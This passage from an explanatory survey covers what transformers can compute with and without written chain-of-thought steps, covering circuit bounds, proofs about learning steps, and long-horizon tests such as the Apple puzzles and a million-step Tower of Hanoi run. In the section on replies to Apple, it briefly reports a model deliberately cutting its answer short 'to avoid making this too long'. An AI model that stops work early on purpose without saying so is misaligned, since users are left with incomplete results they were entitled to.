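He and colleagues checked this on small transformers. They first trained the models to write out the steps for sequences of 32 shuffles, then trained them further with three reinforcement learning algorithms, rewarding only the final answer. The models got between 71% and 80% right with their written steps. With filler text in place of the steps, they got between 1.4% and 1.9% right, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

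A larger network can compute more in one pass. In the shuffle construction, going from 45 layers to 49 doubles the guaranteed length from 1,024 to 2,048. In the example of John's mother, doubling the number of heads raises the threshold from about 14,400 people to about 27,000. In both cases the larger network still has a limit. For P-complete problems, extra layers probably help much less, because no known method merges their steps in pairs.

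### How far the proofs reach

The circuit bounds describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. At any fixed length, a large enough circuit can store every answer, so membership in TC0 does not by itself show that a transformer must fail on a sequence of, say, 1,000 shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal say of their own theorem that transformers may easily solve the "impossible" problems when the input is short, and Peng and colleagues call such complexity results "mere warnings".

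In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers of certain kinds can't recognise parity or balanced brackets at every length. Peng and colleagues recount that other researchers then built transformers that handle both reliably at all practical lengths. Many useful tasks are also well inside the bound. Adding two numbers of any length takes only constant depth, even without majority gates, so the circuit bound doesn't explain why a model gets long additions wrong, though the survey by Yuan and colleagues lists multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer can't compute.

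Transformers can also fail on problems that the bound allows them to solve. He and colleagues trained small transformers on a different set of 60 moves, for which a constant-depth circuit exists. Without written steps, the models got only a quarter of long sequences right, because they had not learned that circuit. Open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters did worse. They scored at most 3% without written steps when the five-object problem was presented as rotations of an object, even with only four rotations to follow. They did equally badly on two sets of moves for which the theory allows a perfect score. Dozens of layers should be enough to follow four rotations, so the failure most likely comes from what these models learned.

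The proofs also assume that the model never reads its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their bound no longer applies once a model can use tokens it has already written, as in a chain of thought.

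## Proofs about written steps and about learning them

A model that can read back what it has written computes with a sequence of shallow circuits instead of a single one, and each circuit can use every token the earlier ones produced. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what computational power this adds and how many tokens it takes. More recently, they have begun to prove when training will find a model that uses the written steps well.

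### Simulating a circuit one token at a time

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth can compute the output of any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens. Each token is the output of one gate. The circuit can be far deeper than the transformer because the transformer runs through its layers again for every gate.

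Their illustration has two input bits and two gates. The bits occupy positions 1 and 2. Gate 3 is a NOT gate that reads bit 1, and gate 4 is an AND gate that reads bit 2 and the output of gate 3. The network's position encodings, the numbers that mark where each token stands in the text, hold the wiring. At each position they give the type of the next gate and the places where its inputs are. Suppose the two bits are 0 and 1:

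1. At position 2, the encoding specifies a NOT gate that reads position 1. Attention fetches the 0 from there, the feed-forward network turns it into a 1, and the model writes 1 at position 3.
2. At position 3, the encoding specifies an AND gate that reads positions 2 and 3. Attention fetches two 1s, the feed-forward network outputs 1, and the model writes the answer, 1, at position 4.

A circuit with a million gates works the same way and takes about a million tokens. The number of layers and the numerical precision stay fixed, but the network's width has to grow with the logarithm of the length so that the encodings can give every gate its own label. One weakness of the theorem is that it describes a family of transformers rather than a single model, because each input length may need a different circuit and therefore different encodings.

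Steps could also help by giving a model more to learn from. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues separated the two effects with the five-object shuffles. They trained some small transformers to write the running result after each shuffle and read it back, and others to predict the same running results without reading them back. Only the first kind solved the task well. The others were mostly about 20% accurate, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

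### What more steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all input lengths to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To continue, the transformer needs the symbol in the machine's current cell. It works out the cell's location from the recorded moves, then uses attention to find the symbol last written there. Attention averages the moves rather than adding them up, so each location comes out divided by the number of tokens so far. The proof rescales these averages so that equal locations match exactly.

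How much written steps add depends on how their number grows with the input length n. If it grows only with the logarithm of n, an input of a million tokens gets about 20 steps, which add very little. If each step is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million possible chains of 20 steps, and a circuit can try them all in parallel without becoming deeper. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues use this argument to show that, under their assumptions about precision, a transformer with so few steps stays within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem that so few steps would help solve.

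With about n steps, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the five-object shuffles. With about n² steps, it can decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These include solving linear equations and evaluating a circuit from its description, which extra layers alone are unlikely to make possible. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

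No fixed power of n is enough steps for transformers to solve every problem in P. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising any reasonable budget of at least n steps to a slightly higher power, say from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve more problems. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. Known simulations between transformers and Turing machines already imply that transformers can solve more problems with n⁹ steps than with n. If one slight increase in the power added nothing, the next would add nothing either, and so on up to n⁹, which would contradict that known result.

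### How many steps a task needs

These constructions show that a certain number of steps is enough. Proving that fewer steps are not enough is harder, and according to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), few such results exist. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed ones in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They study an idealised transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one position at a time.

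A chain can compute the parity of N bits in N tokens by recording, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Amiri and colleagues proved that no chain can be shorter by more than a constant factor. Suppose the chain were much shorter than the input. An adversary could set some of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them, leaving each value in the network dependent on only a few of the other bits. Setting a few more bits would then fix every token in the chain and the answer. But many input bits would still be free, and flipping any one of them would change the parity without changing the answer.

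Similar arguments show that finding the median of N numbers, or a middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers, takes at least on the order of N steps. The school method of multiplication takes about N² steps, but Amiri and colleagues found a chain with about N log N. For thousand-digit numbers, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so the circuit bounds don't explain why models need written steps for them. The better explanation is that models have trouble learning these tasks without written steps. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed earlier that when flipping any input bit changes the answer, a transformer needs weights so finely tuned that small changes ruin them, and training rarely finds such weights for long inputs. In a written chain, each step depends on only a few tokens. When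 Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded if they wrote down at least about one in three of the running parities.

The bounds are for worst-case inputs, and they assume that each attention head reads only one position. Real attention can spread its weight over many positions, and it is an open problem whether this allows much shorter chains that training can also find. If it doesn't, Amiri and colleagues think transformers may need outside tools or a changed architecture even for many problems in TC0.

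### Layers, memory or written tokens

Written steps are one of several ways to get more serial computation. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) compares three of them on questions that break down into a tree of smaller questions. One example is "Which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation?" To answer it, a model has to find the highest mountain in each state, which it can do in parallel, and then compare their elevations.

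One of the three designs is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. The table gives the resources needed for a balanced tree with n nodes, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | What has to grow with n | Total work | Time with unlimited parallel hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep transformer | Layers: log n | n² log² n | log n |
| Recurrent network | Memory: log n to n, depending on input order | n log n to n² | n |
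| Two-layer transformer with a chain of thought | Written tokens: n | n² log² n | n |

If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer all such questions without written steps. The chain of thought lets a very small network handle trees of any size, but the network must write its tokens one at a time. The recurrent network does the least work when its input arrives in a convenient order, but may otherwise have to store nearly all of it. These constructions also assume that the position encodings already describe the tree, so the models don't have to break down the question themselves.

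Yehudai and colleagues link the designs to three proposed ways to improve language models: scaling them up, changing the architecture, or letting them reason for longer. None of the three is clearly best on these questions.

### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can also sample many short chains in parallel and take a majority vote, which is faster than writing one long chain. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved that this is a very poor substitute for a long chain on some problems. In their task, a network of points has two separate parts, and the model must say which of two target points is connected to a starting point.

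The first theorem assumes that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. Under this assumption, one chain of polynomial length can solve the task every time, but a vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does barely better than guessing on some inputs. This is because running the chains in parallel and counting their votes still takes only constant depth.

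To get exact numbers, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with a simpler procedure that can only look up one point's neighbours at a time. If each part of the network is a single path of 100 links, 99 lookups are enough to find the answer. With 49 or fewer, the procedure is right exactly half the time, so taking a vote across repeated runs does not improve its accuracy.

A harder network has a series of forks, each with a short and a long branch that meet again. The procedure can't identify which branch is shorter. With 200 forks, the theorem guarantees at least 98% accuracy if the number of lookups is 2.4 times the length of the shortest route. At 1.2 times that length, accuracy is at most about 50.25%, and raising it to two thirds by voting would require at least about 7,500 independent chains. With 400 forks, reaching two thirds would require more than a billion chains.

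These figures depend on how well the lookup procedure represents a real chain of thought, and Mirtaheri and colleagues defend it only as a plausible simplification. However, they found a similar pattern in a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, where making up for a small cut in the length of each chain could require a large increase in the number of chains.

### Learning steps that work on longer problems

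The proofs so far concern ideal weights, but written steps can also help a trained model by turning an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give the example of 7 × 26. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition has never seen this kind of problem, but it can work out the answer in steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

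When a model reasons in written steps, a mistake in one step changes the later questions. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate word by word is correct for some tasks but not all. Zhang and colleagues prove that the added error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on whether each step shrinks, preserves or magnifies the errors it receives. Without some stability of this kind, the final error can be arbitrarily large even if the model is nearly right on every question.

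Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, ask whether a model that has learned to write correct steps will still do so on problems longer than those it trained on. Their idealised learner is given the correct chains of steps up to some length and picks a simple transformer that reproduces them. The analysis uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Earlier work showed that this kind of learner can extend a procedure to longer inputs if the procedure can be written in C-RASP.

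Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary, any yes-or-no problem with a C-RASP procedure for writing the steps is already in TC0. On a problem outside TC0, the learner therefore keeps failing on some range of longer tests, however long its training examples become. This doesn't contradict the Turing machine simulation, which shows only that suitable weights exist. That simulation has to find the most recent visit to a cell, and transformers have trouble learning to do this at new lengths. They also have trouble copying long strings with repeated parts.

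Two changes to the format remove both obstacles. Each cell gets its own label, which Kraus and colleagues call a signpost, and the chain records each change of value instead of just the new value. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The model can work out by counting that the cell now holds 1, without finding the latest entry. With unlimited signposts, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time.

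In experiments, small transformers trained on parity problems of up to length 30 could handle problems twice as long when they recorded changes, but not when they used the ordinary format. Signposts let models follow shuffles of five objects to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change records improved this further. A real model reads only a limited amount of text, so a limited set of signposts would be enough. But ordinary training may not behave like the idealised learner, and it's often unclear how to write a real-world problem as a list of changing cells.

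### Learning from the final answer alone

Kraus and colleagues give their learner correct steps to copy. In RLVR the model has to discover the steps, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, using two separate chains of n points each. The model gets all the links and a starting point, and must name the last point in that point's chain. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can always do this in one pass. A single-layer transformer can do it by writing out the points in order.

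The model can also score well by wandering back and forth until it happens to reach the right end, and the reward doesn't distinguish this from the direct method. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless proved that training leads to the direct method if a fixed share of the training problems start within a few links of the end. The training time grows roughly as n², and the trained model also handles problems that start much further from the end than those it was trained on.

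If every training problem starts far from the end, at a distance proportional to n, training barely changes the model even after time exponential in n. A weak model on a long route will almost certainly jump to the wrong place at some point, and after that it's equally likely to finish at either end. The reward therefore barely depends on what the model does at any one step, so it gives almost no guidance.

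The theorems cover a simplified single-layer transformer that already moves forward slightly more often than backward. Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on systems of equations. The model reached 52.9% accuracy on the hardest problems when trained only on those, and 96.2% when trained on an even mix of all levels.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a more general condition. They assume that the model already has a set of skills and that training changes only how often it picks each one at each step. For any skill at any step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

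ρ = P(correct answer, if the model picks the skill) / P(correct answer, if it doesn't)

The average update to the skill is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so training reinforces the skill when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1. If ρ is at least 1 + α for the right skill at every step and below 1 for every other skill, the model learns the whole procedure. The training time then grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, multiplied by 1 + 1/α.

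The size of α depends on the task. If a wrong step still leaves a 50% chance of recovering, α is at least 1 however long the procedure is. It is far smaller when the model must find the parity of a subset of 20 bits and discover which bits belong to the subset. One right choice then helps only if all the others are right too, so α is about one in 500,000 for a model that starts by guessing.

A poor base model can fail on a task with no such difficulty. In another of their examples, the model writes two digits, each a 1 or a 2. The checker always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 for half the prompts and never accepts a mixture. If the model writes 1 with probability p each time, starting with a 1 succeeds with probability p, and starting with a 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. These probabilities are equal when p is one third. If p starts above one third, training leads to a perfect score.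 If it starts below, training reinforces 2, 2 and the model gets stuck at 50%, though the architecture could easily represent the right answer.

RLVR therefore needs early successes that come more often from the right steps than from wrong ones. Scale may help in a way the circuit proofs leave out, because a larger or better-trained base model may start above such a threshold where a smaller one starts below it. In principle, a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it can write enough steps, but whether RLVR finds the right steps depends on the base model's early successes and on whether the training data includes problems easy enough to produce them.

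## Controlled tests on longer and altered problems

Researchers test trained models by taking a task that a model performs well and making it longer, or by changing its details without changing the method that solves it. These tests show how trained models behave, while proofs and idealised learners show what a transformer could do. LeCun argues that errors accumulate, which is one reason to expect models to fail on longer tasks.

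### Why long chains might fail

LeCun presented the argument at a debate in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means producing text one token at a time.) If a model makes an error with probability e at each step, and any error ruins the answer, it completes n steps correctly with probability

(1 − e)^n

With a per-step error rate of 1%, the chance of success falls to 50% at about 69 steps, and lowering the rate to 0.1% extends this to about 693 steps.

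Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula assumes the error rate is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The formula also counts the whole output as wrong if it contains any error. This suits long multiplication better than an essay, because an essay can be good in many different wordings. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent restatement of the argument, allows for this by accepting any output within a set distance of a reference answer, such as a program that fails only a few tests.

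The argument that errors compound with each step also depends on whether a "step" is a token or a piece of reasoning. If every token had a 1% chance of a fatal error, a 1,000-token answer would succeed about once in 23,000 tries, yet models routinely write several coherent pages. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) concludes that errors cluster on a small share of key tokens. The argument therefore fails for tokens, but it could still apply to pieces of reasoning, since a long calculation has many key steps.

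Correction makes a bigger difference. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, derived a version of the formula for a model that sometimes recovers. Let c be the chance that a model with a wrong running result gets back to the right one at the next step. After many steps, the probability of being right settles at no more than

c / (c + e)

With e at 1% and c at 9%, this bound is 90%, however long the chain is. If the model never recovers, the bound is zero. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than e because a model that carries on from a wrong number will seldom land on the right one by chance. A model that rechecks its own work could have a much higher c, so the strength of the argument depends on how well models catch their mistakes.

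### Multiplication, logic puzzles and altered word problems

Dziri and colleagues also ran experiments on three tasks that they could make larger. The first was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house. The third was picking numbers with the largest possible sum from a list, without picking any two that are next to each other in the list. From 3, 5, 4, for example, the best choice is 3 and 4.

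On three-digit by three-digit multiplication, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy on all three tasks fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest, and giving the models examples with solutions did not change the trend. Training GPT-3 on one task at a time made it almost perfect at the sizes it had practised, but it failed on larger ones, as with the multiplication results described earlier. Training on fully worked solutions did not fix this, nor did continuing to train long after the model had mastered its training problems, in runs that cost $40,000 and $50,000.

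To find out how the models reached correct answers, the researchers drew each calculation as a graph of small steps and counted how often each part of the graph appeared in the training data. The parts behind correct answers appeared much more often than the parts behind wrong ones. Models also tended to get the first and last digits of a product right when the middle was wrong. Those digits are easy to guess without the whole calculation. For example, the last digit of 347 × 68 depends only on 7 × 8.

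Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching familiar sub-problems instead of applying a general method. The frequency counts alone don't prove this, since a model that had partly learned the method would also do best on the parts it had practised most. A stronger clue is that on four-digit by two-digit multiplications outside the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the written working, so the model can't have got those answers by following its working faithfully.

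In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple altered school-level maths word problems and found that models' accuracy fell even when only the numbers changed. Adding one clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. The models tested date from before reasoning models, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

New numbers trouble later models much less. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 freshly generated integers in one answer, though these were plain sums with no misleading clauses. Familiarity may still have helped the reasoning models of early 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. The models might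 have seen the older questions in training, so the researchers used puzzles instead.

### The Apple puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Goal | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
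| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

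"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

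On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models' thinking grew longer as the puzzles grew, but it started to shrink near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

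The researchers also put a solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The Tower of Hanoi method was a direct procedure for finding every move, while the Checker Jumping method was a trial-and-error search that backs up from dead ends, which left the model with a lot of searching to do. The Tower of Hanoi result is therefore better evidence than the Checker Jumping result that the models had trouble following instructions.

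The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. In River Crossing, it typically went wrong by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data included few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web.

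### Replies to Apple, and what survives them

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says was written mostly by Claude Opus. One of its objections is that some solutions were too long for the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens a move, the solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all cases above 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the 255-move solution takes only about 2,600 tokens.

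Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and argues that models cut their answers short on purpose. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". This probably explains some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

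Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and the graders had marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too, noting that most models had already failed at three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a rerun with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable cases. The model easily solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers split the task into smaller parts.

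Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and they took under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. In any case, a model that writes the program shows that it knows the method, but the computer then carries out the 32,767 moves, whereas Apple's test required the model to carry them out itself.

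So the replies don't refute the failures at about eight disks or the finding that step-by-step instructions didn't help. But these results don't show that the models lacked the method. A model that made errors on 1% of moves would have a 73% chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks, but only an 8% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse.

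A steady error rate can't explain the drop in effort, however. It also predicts that the first mistake will come at about the same point whatever the size of the puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks, while with 12 it went wrong before move 50.

### Following a plan for thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires no planning by the model. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model must look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

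They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge. This is the paper's main argument for continued scaling, since a gain in accuracy that looks minor on a short test can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

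The models also made more errors per turn as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Every model, including the largest, did worse as the researchers added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a string of mistakes with more mistakes, so real performance can be worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

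Reasoning models did not have this problem. When Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. But the software also deletes a model's earlier thinking from the conversation, which may lead it to work out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier conversation helped ordinary models too, so training may not be the only cause.

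The researchers then measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Ordinary models that answered directly handled at most six. Writing out steps helped a lot, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason did best. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and never corrected, these results would imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

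These results undercut the idea that language models cannot get past a few hundred steps. But addition is unusually forgiving, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups. It can't reorder or group a chain of moves this way if each move depends on the position after the previous one. Sinha and colleagues say success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

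### A million moves without an error

The moves in the Tower of Hanoi do depend on one another. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

The system, called MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. The prompt gives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. No call includes a long history, so old mistakes can't accumulate in the prompt. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, which suggests that the models Apple tested had trouble because they wrote the whole solution in one long answer.

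Even so, an error rate of one in a thousand would make a million correct moves in a row practically impossible. The software therefore repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is wrong with probability e, and always gives the same wrong answer when it is, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))^k)

The chance of completing the whole task is the chance that voting picks the right move, raised to the power of the number of moves. If one vote in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run of 1,048,575 moves, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system made no errors.

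The formula assumes that repeated attempts at a move don't share mistakes. This was nearly true, but the model repeatedly made errors on a few positions, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared mistakes, the software discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive.

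Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting barely helped on their task, but they applied it to whole answers. If hardly any complete answers are right, the majority answer won't be right either. MAKER uses voting to choose each move, before a mistake can affect the next one. The moves still happen one after another, and only the repeated attempts at each move run in parallel.

The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and each step had a correct answer that the software could compare exactly. They acknowledge that a few lines of code would also have solved the puzzle. But the experiment shows that a model's error rate per step does not limit the length of a task if software can split the task into steps and check each one by repetition. This took no extra training and no larger model. Many real tasks don't come with such a breakdown, and Meyerson and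 colleagues leave open how often a model could find one for itself.

### Where long reasoning still breaks down

Three studies from 2026 found that models without such support still fail on longer problems. Of these, *The Deterministic Horizon* argues most directly for an architectural limit. In its main puzzle, the model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Any valid sequence of swaps counts, so a model could solve the puzzle by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.

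Accuracy for the twelve models fell below 50% once puzzles needed 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. The threshold was 22 swaps for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for o3 and 31 for o3-mini, all far below GPT-5's 2,176 additions. One likely reason is that addition requires tracking only a single running total, while the puzzles require tracking a whole row. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, so they might have done better at a higher setting.

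GPT-4o's results are consistent with an error rate that starts at about 2% per swap and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further swap. At a constant 2%, the chance of a correct answer would fall to 50% after 34 swaps. With the increase, it falls to 50% after 22. The paper suggests that as the text grows, attention spreads over more positions, which makes the current state harder to pick out. In open models, attention did spread out as accuracy fell, but both also change with length, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. The error rates are estimates from the overall accuracy curve and were not measured at each step.

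The case for an architectural limit rests mainly on how little prompting and training helped. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, asking for longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and stating the right number of swaps raised it by about six. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions added 0.9 points. Access to a program that solves the puzzle raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

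One training run on a small model is weak evidence that training can't raise the limit, and the paper calls for tests with larger models and more data. It also found that the threshold depends on scale. Models with about 70 billion parameters reached 28 swaps, compared with 19 or 20 for models a tenth of that size. But o3-mini tracked more swaps than the larger o3, which the paper attributes to how o3-mini reasons. As described earlier, the newer models GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 also lost track of variables when the list of swaps and increments was long enough.

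In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of smaller models to find out why they make mistakes. They gave four open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, seven kinds of problem that could be made longer without changing the method. As the problems got longer, one or two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the decline in accuracy. In a parity problem that involved 50 people's actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. This contradicts the assumption that errors are equally likely at every step.

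Models often contained signals for both the right and wrong answers at the tokens where they made errors. Some attention heads strengthened the wrong signal and weakened the right one, and switching off a single head often restored the correct answer. Li and colleagues built a tool that predicts when to intervene and which head to switch off, and it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.8 points. When they gave the tool the exact locations of the errors, average accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. The model could produce the correct token with the same layers and one head switched off, so its architecture was not what prevented it from getting those steps right. It is not yet known whether the same is true of much larger models.

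Writing out the steps can itself cause failures on long problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to judge whether statements in formal logic were true. Some models learned to write a full proof before the verdict, while others learned to give the verdict immediately. The models trained on problems with proofs up to the median length and were tested on problems with longer proofs.

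Models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered at once when the statements were varied and their proofs fairly short. They did worse, by as much as 50 percentage points, when the statements were all alike and the proofs very long. The statements with long proofs were versions of the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must contain two pigeons. Proofs of these versions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

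Models that wrote proofs gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on long problems they often kept writing and never reached a verdict. A model that answers immediately can't fail this way, and it may also find a shortcut when all the statements are similar. Tong and colleagues caution that their models learned by copying proofs from a search program, including its dead ends, and were not rewarded for reaching a correct verdict. Reinforcement learning on the final answer would penalise a proof that never ends, so reasoning models trained that way might behave differently.

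## Tests in which models must answer at once

When a model fails at a long written solution, it is hard to tell whether a single forward pass was too weak or the model made a mistake somewhere in thousands of tokens. Testers can separate the two by making the model answer immediately. An example is the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that can write out its steps will write 86 and then look up the element, but a model that must begin its reply with "radon" has to look up the age and then the element in one pass.

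Researchers call this a two-hop question and the item in the middle, here 86, the bridge. The model must do the second lookup in a higher layer than the first, because a result from a high layer can't return to a lower one until the model writes a token. A model that can't write out steps is therefore limited to the serial computation its layers provide. But a wrong answer may mean either that the model had too few layers or that training didn't produce weights that use them well.

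### Ruling out remembered answers

A right answer doesn't prove that the model did two lookups. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model can answer correctly without doing both. If a web page in its training data mentions Tesla and radon together, the model may have linked the two directly. It may also guess the most common answer for that type of question, such as the United States when the question asks for a country.

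To block the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose starting item and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. To block the second, they asked each question again without its key detail, for example "the year the person was born" with no name, and dropped the question if the model still got it right. They also dropped replies in which the model wrote out the bridge.

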